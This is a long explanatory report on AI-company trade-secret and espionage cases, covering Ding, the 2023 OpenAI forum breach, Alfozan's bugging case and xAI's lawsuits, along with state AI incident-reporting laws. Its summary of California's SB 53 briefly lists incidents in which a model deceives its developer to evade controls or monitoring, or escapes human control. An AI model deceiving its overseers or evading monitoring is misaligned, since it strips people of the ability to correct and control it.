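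The sentence was harsher than the defence had requested, though far below the maximum. In a roughly comparable case in 2020, another San Francisco judge, William Alsup, gave the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski 18 months for stealing Google's trade secrets as he left for Uber. *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (Rosenblatt, 2020) reports that prosecutors had asked for prison as a deterrent. Ding received about two-thirds of Levandowski's term, although a jury had convicted him of seven thefts.

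### The appeals

ABC News reported in October 2026 that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. Appeals from the San Francisco court go to the Ninth Circuit.

Prosecutors can appeal because the jury convicted Ding. They could not have appealed if the jury had acquitted him, because the Constitution forbids a second trial for the same crime. If they win, the Ninth Circuit can restore the verdict without another trial, and Ding would face sentencing for economic espionage.

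The standard for such an appeal, which The Next Web calls demanding, mostly constrains the judge who sets aside a jury's verdict. The appeals judges will ask the same question Chhabria asked, and they must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. The government needs to persuade them only that some rational juror could have inferred the intent, not that this inference was the best one.

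### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investor

On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after the sentence, the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities that were connected with Ding but had not been on trial. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which allows sanctions on foreign people and organisations involved in significant thefts of US trade secrets. The department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

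The five are Zhisuan; the company that runs the start-up programme MiraclePlus; two MiraclePlus investment funds; and a firm that one of those funds owns. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), the department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in the theft or benefited from it, and MiraclePlus had provided financial or other support connected to the theft. The department added the other three only because of their ties to MiraclePlus.

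A government department made these findings, and no judge or jury has tested them. The criminal trial gives some support to the case against Zhisuan, because Ding founded the company and Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit it.

The State Department found that the theft occurred on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had uploaded more than half of the 105 documents in the summer of 2022, so its finding must be based on what he took or copied in 2023.

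The decision on MiraclePlus is harder to reconcile with the trial, where prosecutors described MiraclePlus as an organisation that Ding had deceived. Ding signed its investment agreement in November 2023, about seven months after the last charged upload. The money could have helped him exploit the stolen files, but it could not have paid for those uploads.

In its *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), the Treasury Department's sanctions office, OFAC, blocked the property of the two funds and the firm below them. It also banned nearly all transactions with them, except imports of goods, and barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt. People who already do business with the five sanctioned entities have until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain transactions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities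 Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). The two funds are also called Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests that they invest Chinese currency. If so, losing access to US banks may hurt them less than it would hurt a fund that invests dollars.

China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's achievements in AI came from its own long-term research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

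### Do such prosecutions single out people of Chinese origin?

Critics of US trade-secret prosecutions say the cases target people of Chinese origin. Chhabria raised a related concern at a hearing in April 2025, when he was considering whether to dismiss the espionage counts. He said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. He also indicated that he would probably let the charges stand.

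Chhabria's remark concerned the country involved, not Ding's ancestry, and it was not a finding of discrimination. Prosecutors might pursue a theft for a Chinese company more readily because they regard China as a rival, whoever the thief is. Choosing defendants by ancestry would be discrimination. But a policy aimed at China can still mostly affect people of Chinese origin, because they are more likely to have work and family connections there.

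After the trial, the defence claimed that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Lawyers may remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. Judge Chhabria rejected the claim in June 2026 and refused to order a new trial on that ground.

Earlier cases give the broader objection more weight. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the Justice Department began a crackdown on academic scientists with ties to China. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first of them to stand trial, on fraud charges related to his work in China. The jurors could not agree, and the judge then acquitted him, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reported. The judge concluded that Hu had faced confusing rules and had made no definitive attempt to deceive the government. Ding, by contrast,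 copied more than a thousand of his employer's files and signed a false statement that he had destroyed them.

The Justice Department presents its cases as a defence of American technology. In a department statement after the verdict, Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, promised to protect that technology from "foreign interests that seek to gain an unfair competitive advantage". That is a reason to prosecute thefts committed for foreign companies, but it does not show whether the department treats China differently from other countries.

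Levandowski's case is a better argument for the government. He took Google's secrets to an American company, and prosecutors still sought prison. They might well have charged Ding with theft wherever he came from and wherever he took the secrets. But the comparison doesn't support the economic espionage charges, which require that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors added those charges eleven months after the first indictment, and Chhabria doubted both before and after the trial that Ding had the required intent.

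## What happened in the 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum?

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and its board, but not the public or the police. The New York Times revealed the breach on 4 July 2024. No known criminal case followed, so there is no trial evidence like that against Linwei Ding. Outsiders have only what two anonymous people told the newspaper, a few sentences from OpenAI, and the account of a former employee who had fallen out with the company.

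### What the hacker reached

The Times's sources were familiar with the incident and asked for anonymity because the information was sensitive. According to their account, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the hacker took details from discussions of OpenAI's latest technologies but did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. By that account, the theft involved neither model weights nor the code behind OpenAI's products.

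A forum can still hold valuable secrets. Some of the methods in RAND's study can be described in a few sentences, as engineers do when they explain their work to a colleague. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its design, so posts about it could have been useful to a competitor. But the Times did not describe any of the posts, and "details" about a technology could mean a complete training recipe or a remark about a bug.

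It is also unclear how much harm such a theft could have done outside the company. Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. She was talking about the danger to the public from the models of that time, which were much weaker than today's. A stolen method that doesn't endanger the public can still save a competitor months of work.

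OpenAI's statements support the claim that there was a breach, but they leave out what the hacker took. A spokesperson told Fox Business, for *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue" and had informed its board and employees the year before. The company sent Jackson (2024) almost the same sentence for *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*. Other outlets relied on the Times for what was taken, so their articles add no independent evidence about it, even where their details differ. Jackson, for example, wrote of "hackers", although the Times's sources described one.

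### Why OpenAI kept quiet

Executives told employees about the breach in April 2023, at an all-staff meeting at the company's San Francisco offices. According to the Times's sources, the executives decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since in their view the intruder was a private person with "no known ties" to any foreign state. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

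The first reason fits the breach-notification laws of the time, but the loss could still have been significant. A stolen training method would have posed little risk to customers, but OpenAI could have lost a lead over its competitors.

The second reason, that the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, is weaker. The sources did not explain how executives reached their view of the hacker, and "no known ties" may only mean that the company had found none. The FBI could have checked this using search warrants and intelligence that OpenAI did not have. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a foreign government later. And trade-secret theft can be a federal crime even when no foreign government is involved, so the lack of foreign ties was not in itself a reason to leave the FBI out.

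Some employees feared that if one person could get in, China or another foreign adversary could too, and might steal technology that would eventually endanger US national security. The breach also led staff to question how seriously OpenAI took security.

### The memo and the dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best known of the critics, was a technical programme manager on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. The Times reported that after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

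Aschenbrenner gave his side in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a long June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend and mostly accepted his account. Aschenbrenner said he had written the memo in 2023 because he thought OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to protect model weights and key algorithmic secrets from foreign actors. He first showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, most of whom called it helpful. After a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members.

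He said he learned within days that the leadership was very unhappy that he had gone to the board, which had apparently pressed them about security. The HR department gave him a formal warning. He said an HR employee told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

The stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a different document. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Morris (2024) summarised that report in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* as an allegation of leaks to journalists. Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing a sensitive reference. He said that when he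 asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation.

He and OpenAI disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal:

- Aschenbrenner said the company told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason. When Patel pressed him, he made the claim more precise: OpenAI had fired him over the document, instead of giving him a warning, because he already had a warning for the memo.
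- OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". NDTV carried a similar denial after the podcast. The company also told the Times that it disagreed with his descriptions of its security.

These statements can be partly reconciled. OpenAI could regard the alleged leak as the cause of the dismissal and still have punished it more severely because of the earlier warning. Its denial refers to his concerns but does not mention the warning. The HR warning and the notes of his dismissal meeting could show whether the warning affected the decision, but neither side appears to have published them. Transformer asked the company about his account in June 2024 for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* and got no reply.

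Each side also had something to gain from its version of events. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm and had just published a series of essays on related themes, so he benefited from a story in which OpenAI punished his foresight. OpenAI was facing complaints from current and former staff that employees feared retaliation for speaking up. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth nearly $1 million rather than sign the agreement that came with it, which suggests he cared about being free to speak but doesn't show that his account is right. He also conceded that he had annoyed people and could have been more diplomatic.

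The incident he described may not have been the forum breach. The Times wrote that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast, but he did not say there what the incident was. According to a note on Patel's transcript, an item once linked there was not the one he meant, but the note does not identify the right one. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Fortune (2025) puts his time at OpenAI at about a year, and he said he left just before his "cliff", when a new employee's first equity vests, usually after twelve months. He would then have arrived around April 2023, when executives were already telling staff about the breach. Yet he said he wrote the memo a few weeks before the incident. He may have counted from the day he heard about it, remembered the order wrongly, or meant another incident that has never become public.

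In response to the wider criticism, Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the Times that the company had begun investing in security "years before ChatGPT". In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Federal and California laws prohibit OpenAI from refusing to hire foreigners, so it could not have addressed Aschenbrenner's concern that way.

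### What is still unknown

Nothing made public since July 2024 appears to answer the main questions about the breach.

- **How the hacker got in.** A stolen password, a flaw in the messaging software and help from an employee would each point to a different weakness. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem but not what the problem was.
- **How long the access lasted.** Old posts stay on a forum, so even a short visit could have exposed years of discussion. A longer one would have let the hacker follow new work as it happened.
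- **How OpenAI noticed.** Its own monitoring may have caught the hacker, or someone outside may have told the company, as happened to Google with Ding. Without the dates of the first access and the discovery, nobody outside can work out the detection lag.
- **What became of the material.** The hacker may have sold it, kept it or deleted it. No competitor's product has been publicly traced to it, but a borrowed idea is hard to recognise in a finished model.

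### Would OpenAI have to report such a breach today?

Two US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents, but neither law seems to cover the theft of design discussions. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to developers of "frontier models", which they define as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

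SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
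4. a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The forum breach fails both parts of the first test, because it exposed forum posts rather than model weights and nobody was hurt. The last two kinds concern a model's behaviour rather than a human hacker's.

The second kind involves "catastrophic risk", which includes more than a billion dollars of damage to property or loss of it, and "property" includes intangible property. A company might value its secrets at more than that. But a person breaking into a forum would not qualify, because the loss must come from an incident in which a frontier model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

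A break-in by an AI agent acting on its own might qualify, if a court accepted that copying a secret is a "loss" to an owner who still has it. Even then, the developer of the attacking model would seem to have the duty to report, because the law requires developers to report incidents involving their own models.

New York's final definition is nearly identical. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists the same four kinds of incident and also counts intangible property, though not a fall in the value of a company's shares. The main difference is the reporting deadline. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

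An earlier version of the New York law was broader and did not require anyone to have been hurt. According to the National Law Review, reportable incidents included theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The legislature dropped that version in March 2026. California had narrowed its own bill in a similar way, with amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

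| What an intruder steals | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design discussions from a forum | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| Model weights, with nobody hurt | Generally not reportable | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Generally not reportable |
| Model weights, leading to death or injury | Reportable within 15 days | Reportable within 72 hours | Reportable within 72 hours |

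The rules on prevention also focus on weights. Large developers must publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, this description must cover the practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised transfer. A company could fully meet that requirement and still leave its internal forum poorly guarded.

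Even a theft that must be reported might not become public. In California the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised summaries. The two offices may pass reports to other government bodies, so the FBI might learn of a theft without the public knowing. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to cover stolen designs without a new law.

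## Which other AI company employees have faced criminal charges?

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a room where the company's executives met. He is charged with illegal recording and has pleaded not guilty. In February 2026, prosecutors announced charges against three engineers accused of taking processor secrets from Google and other companies to Iran. Neither case includes a charge of economic espionage.

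### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes him as a product team engineer. The account of how OpenAI found the recorder comes mainly from the government's allegations in the criminal complaint, which the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises.

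On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, and dealings with governments and business partners. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before staff found the device. He had no authority to use the room or join those meetings.

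The cameras also recorded him looking behind the television. A caption in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* dates that image to 5 October, five days after the discovery. A caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage shows him planting the recorder that day, which conflicts with the dates in the complaint. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) resolves the conflict by reporting that, according to prosecutors, he checked behind the television after installing the device. The footage is damaging even though it does not show the installation, because someone who knew nothing about a recorder would have had little reason to look behind the television.

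OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to "understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified the employee who planted it. It reported him to the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI also fired him. In its statement, quoted in Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026), the company did not explain what the models did or why anyone had looked behind the television. The models may have examined the hardware, searched the camera footage, or both. The footage is likely to matter more at trial because jurors can watch it themselves.

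The company called the recorder sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and audio monitoring. But an engineer could have built it without help from an intelligence service. According to allegations quoted in The Jerusalem Post, Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to "build a continuous audio recorder". He also allegedly asked about listening live, starting a recording when someone spoke, and encrypting the memory card.

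### How much he allegedly recorded

The recorder behind the television was in place for about two days, but prosecutors now say the recording went on much longer. They told the court they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to a CNBC report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

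A recorder installed on 28 September could not have captured meetings earlier that month. If the prosecutors' dates are right, Alfozan must have used another device or placed the same one in the building before then. The Department of Justice calls the recorder behind the television "Recording Device 1", which implies that investigators know of at least one more. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place other recorders around the building. The company may therefore have taken weeks, rather than two days, to discover the recording.

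Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds, citing investigators, that foreign government representatives were present in at least one recording and that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content. Focal News is a small local outlet, so these details need more caution than those in the complaint.

When OpenAI announced the arrest, it said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover what people said in the room. Executives may talk more about strategy than training methods, and no recording has been made public, so outsiders cannot tell how much a competitor could have learned.

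### What the charge covers

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of using, or "endeavoring to use", a device to intercept spoken conversations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, half the maximum for trade-secret theft.

This charge is simpler to prove than theft of a trade secret. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone in the room discussed a secret, that the information was valuable, or that Alfozan meant it to benefit someone else. The word "endeavoring" means an unsuccessful attempt is enough. Federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so it matters whether Alfozan was present. In a November court filing quoted by Focal News, prosecutors wrote that he had recorded many meetings that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend".

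Officials described the case in much broader terms than the charge. When they announced the arrest, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, spoke of people "who seek to steal our technology". But AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) points out that the complaint does not allege spying. By mid-October, prosecutors had not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings.

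Prosecutors could still add charges, as they did in Ding's case. The recordings could help them show that Alfozan obtained trade secrets, if the conversations contained any. For a theft charge, they would also have to prove the required intent.

### How strong is the evidence of a Saudi connection?

A good deal of evidence indicates that Alfozan had contacts in Saudi Arabia and was considering work there, but prosecutors have not publicly produced evidence that he recorded OpenAI for anyone in the country.

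According to a court filing described by WIRED and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages in 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family who was allegedly recruiting him for a planned AI project. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. Focal News reports that he also messaged representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. CNBC found that he was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm that also lists a prince as a partner, but reported no accusation against the prince.

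These contacts give Alfozan a possible motive, since inside knowledge of OpenAI could have made him more valuable to a new AI project. A Saudi engineer looking for a senior job at home would also be expected to have such contacts. Prosecutors say he told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested, according to Ortutay and Marcelo. This suggests he was thinking about his own finances, although it does not rule out a plan to take information with him.

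Prosecutors also noted that Alfozan had one-way tickets for himself, his wife and their infant son to fly to Riyadh on 12 October, three days after his arrest. His lawyers said the family planned to spend his paternity leave of about two months in Saudi Arabia, and that he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the devices were allegedly installed.

If the lawyers' date is right, Alfozan did not book the trip because OpenAI had found the recorder. The date is less useful for judging whether he planned to leave with the recordings. It puts the purchase no later than about mid-September, and prosecutors say he was recording throughout that month, so he may already have started when he bought the tickets. The one-way tickets could mean that the move was permanent or that the family had not yet chosen a return date.

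Alfozan's wife and son left the day after his arrest. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official booked and paid for their tickets, which were in business class, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to cover his bail. This is strong evidence that the Saudi government wanted to help Alfozan after his arrest, but weak evidence that it had asked him to record anything. A state may help a citizen, particularly one with influential friends, without having been involved in what he did.

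In a November motion, David Rizk, one of Alfozan's lawyers, wrote that the government had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a CNBC report. Prosecutors replied that Rizk was wrongly assuming their investigation was complete. They also said that many of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets".

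The two positions could both be true, since prosecutors may have recordings of valuable conversations but lack evidence of why Alfozan made them or whom he meant to help. The phrase "no new evidence" is the defence's description of what the government admitted, and it leaves open how much weight the older evidence deserves.

Prosecutors lost the espionage counts against Ding because their evidence about the Chinese state dated from after the theft. If they charged Alfozan with espionage, they would not have the same timing problem, because some of his alleged messages with the royal came before the recordings. They would still need to connect the messages to the recordings, and the messages described so far are about a job.

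### Bail and the trial date

Alex Tse, the magistrate judge handling bail, first kept Alfozan in jail. On 19 October he found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The defence argued that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had a citizenship interview due the next month. Alfozan offered to put up almost all his assets, about $1 million. Tse doubted that this would keep him in the country, because the Saudi government might repay him. Tse asked whether the consulate would pay even a $10 million bond, and compared its offer to a "blank check".

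Alfozan's lawyers asked again for his release in November, and on the 24th Tse agreed to a $1 million bond. Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three longtime friends guaranteed the rest, AFP reported. This partly addressed Tse's earlier concern, since the friends would lose money if he fled. Alfozan also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California.

"There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said at the hearing, where he was deciding whether a charge of illegal recording justified keeping Alfozan in jail before trial. The remark accurately describes the case prosecutors had brought, but it is not a finding that Alfozan is innocent or had no link to the Saudi government.

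The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his Saudi connections gave him as much reason to flee as when Tse first detained him. His lawyer said he had complied with every condition and was not a flight risk. KQED reported that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

The trial is set to begin on 20 January 2027 before Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case. The defence had asked for a speedy trial. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Chhabria set the date on 17 November, he said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors were also contesting the defence's plan to review evidence with Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. That plan might be controversial if the evidence includes recordings of OpenAI's executives.

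### The engineers accused of taking secrets to Iran

The case announced in February 2026 is closer to an ordinary trade-secret prosecution. A federal grand jury in San Jose indicted a married couple and the wife's sister for conspiracy, trade-secret theft and obstruction of justice. The sisters had worked at Google, and the husband worked for another company that designs mobile processors.

According to the indictment, the wife sent hundreds of Google files to a messaging platform, into channels named after the three defendants. Google's security systems detected her activity in August 2023, and the company cut off her access. She then signed a statement that she had not shared Google's confidential information, and Ding signed a similar one four months later.

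The indictment alleges that the couple then photographed computer screens instead of transferring files. Software that monitors uploads would not have detected this, because a phone's camera leaves no record on the company's network. In December 2023, the night before the couple flew to Iran, the wife allegedly took about two dozen photographs of her husband's work screen. Prosecutors say those photographs were opened on one of her devices while she was in Iran.

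The grand jury did not charge economic espionage, and opening files in Iran does not by itself mean that anyone gave them to the Iranian government. The connection with AI is also weak, because the alleged secrets concerned the security and cryptography of processors for mobile devices. These chips can run small AI models, but the alleged secrets did not include designs for the data-centre chips and supercomputers described in Ding's files. The case is more useful as evidence of how insiders may take information from a company that also develops AI.

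## What did xAI's lawsuits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI establish?

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying its secrets before he left for OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI as well, alleging that the company was hiring xAI's staff to get those secrets. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit against OpenAI for good in June 2026, because xAI had not alleged enough facts to connect OpenAI to any theft. She did not decide whether Li or anyone else took files, and the suit against Li was still open then.

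### What xAI says Li did

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok, the model behind its chatbot. Most details of his departure come from xAI's *Complaint* (2025), so they are xAI's account only.

In the summer of 2025 xAI arranged for Li to sell about $7 million of his shares in the company. He received the last payment on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He resigned three days later. On his last day, 1 August, he signed a statement that he had returned all of the company's documents.

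At first xAI described the files only vaguely, as AI technologies with better features than ChatGPT's. By a hearing on 2 September it was accusing Li of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). xAI claimed the material could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. No court has tested that estimate, and xAI had a reason to make it high. OpenAI already had its own software for training models, so xAI's code would probably have been most useful for the methods it revealed.

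xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its data loss prevention software. The detection lag was therefore 17 days, compared with more than nineteen months for Linwei Ding's first uploads at Google. Even so, Li had already been gone for ten days. He had also deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, according to xAI. The security software evidently kept a record that he had not erased.

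The company sent Li a letter that day demanding the files back. He hired a criminal defence lawyer and met xAI's representatives on 14 and 15 August. xAI says he admitted at those meetings, and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files intentionally and tried to hide it. On 18 August he agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts. xAI then found that he had changed the password to the most important account on the day he received the letter. His lawyer said Li did not remember the new password. xAI sued him on 28 August for trade-secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and a violation of California's computer-access law.

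Stempel (2026) reported in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that Li denies wrongdoing. His denial is hard to reconcile with the admissions xAI describes, but he may dispute xAI's description of what he said, or accept that he copied files but deny that they held trade secrets. A handwritten confession would be strong evidence, especially since Li's lawyer was with him, but outsiders know about it mainly from xAI's complaint.

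### The restraining order and the FBI's searches

Lin granted a temporary restraining order against Li on 2 September 2025. Bloomberg Law reported that his lawyer conceded early in the hearing that she would issue one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to:

- hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information;
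- list every place where he had stored such information;
- answer xAI's questions under oath and sit for a deposition within ten days;
- take no role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and not discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that it had deleted all its information in his possession.

The last condition nearly blocked Li's new job, which a federal court cannot do outright in a trade-secret case. Lin made the restriction temporary and tied it to the deletion of the files. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never worked there.

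Courts issue temporary restraining orders quickly and on limited evidence. Lin decided that xAI had shown enough to justify one, which suggests that its claim against Li was at least serious, but she did not find that he had stolen anything.

The FBI was also investigating Li. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes court filings in which Li said that agents searched him, his home, his car and his hotel room the day before xAI sued. They took three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive. Li also told the court that he had been formally notified that he was the subject of a federal criminal investigation.

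The investigation complicated the civil case because prosecutors could use anything Li told xAI under oath, and the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Lin therefore let him identify the parts of her order he refused to obey on that ground, and asked both sides to argue whether she should enforce them anyway. She thought the bans on using the files, destroying evidence and working for a competitor did not raise a Fifth Amendment problem.

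In June 2026 Stempel reported that xAI was still suing Li, and did not mention any criminal charge against him.

### The case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It said it had discovered a "deeply troubling pattern" of hiring while investigating Li, according to Claims Journal (2025). The suit was one of several between the companies. Musk helped to found OpenAI and has since fought it repeatedly in court. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claim that it had betrayed its original mission as a nonprofit.

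The suit named eight engineers and executives who had left xAI for OpenAI at about the same time. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) and Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* describe xAI's accusations against them.

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Material allegedly taken or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Xuechen Li | Uploaded files to a personal cloud account | The entire source code |
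| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied files to a personal device | Source code, and a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed future products and contracts |
| Two others | Kept messages on personal devices after leaving, and later shared information from them with an unidentified third party | Work chats |
| One other | Refused to certify, after leaving, how he had handled confidential information | None specified |
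| One other | Tried to open internal information about data centres and hiring after starting at OpenAI | None, because the attempt failed |
| Two others | Left for OpenAI | None |

Only four of the eight had allegedly taken or kept any material, and one of those four, Li, never started at OpenAI.

OpenAI's answer to the suit may weaken the allegation about work chats. OpenAI (2025) said that xAI had its staff use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, and that in some cases xAI kept sending information to people who had left the company and had tried to leave the chats. If that is true, old messages on a former employee's phone are poor evidence of theft, and they might help a defendant argue that xAI did not take reasonable measures to protect its secrets.

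OpenAI also defended one of the eight, an unnamed senior finance executive whom xAI had accused of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its information. OpenAI said that he left because he objected to unlawful conduct at xAI, and that he had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks after leaving. xAI did not accuse him of taking documents.

xAI's evidence about OpenAI's own conduct concerned a recruiter who had exchanged messages with both Li and Fraiture on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. On 24 July, the day before Li allegedly copied the files, she told him that she was sending a link. xAI said it believed that the link led to a cloud storage location, which made it sound like a place to deliver stolen code.

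In a filing that reproduced the recruiter's emails, OpenAI replied that the link opened a folder of documents about pay and benefits, and that Li could not upload anything to it. OpenAI also pointed out that xAI had accused Li of uploading the code to his own account, not to OpenAI's folder. If OpenAI's description is right, the link does not help explain the copying.

### Why Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026

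xAI revised its complaint in October 2025, and OpenAI asked Lin to dismiss the new version. Lin had to ask only whether xAI's allegations, taken as true, made misconduct plausible and not merely possible, so she did not need to decide whose account of the link was right. On 24 February she dismissed the suit, but gave xAI until 17 March to try again.

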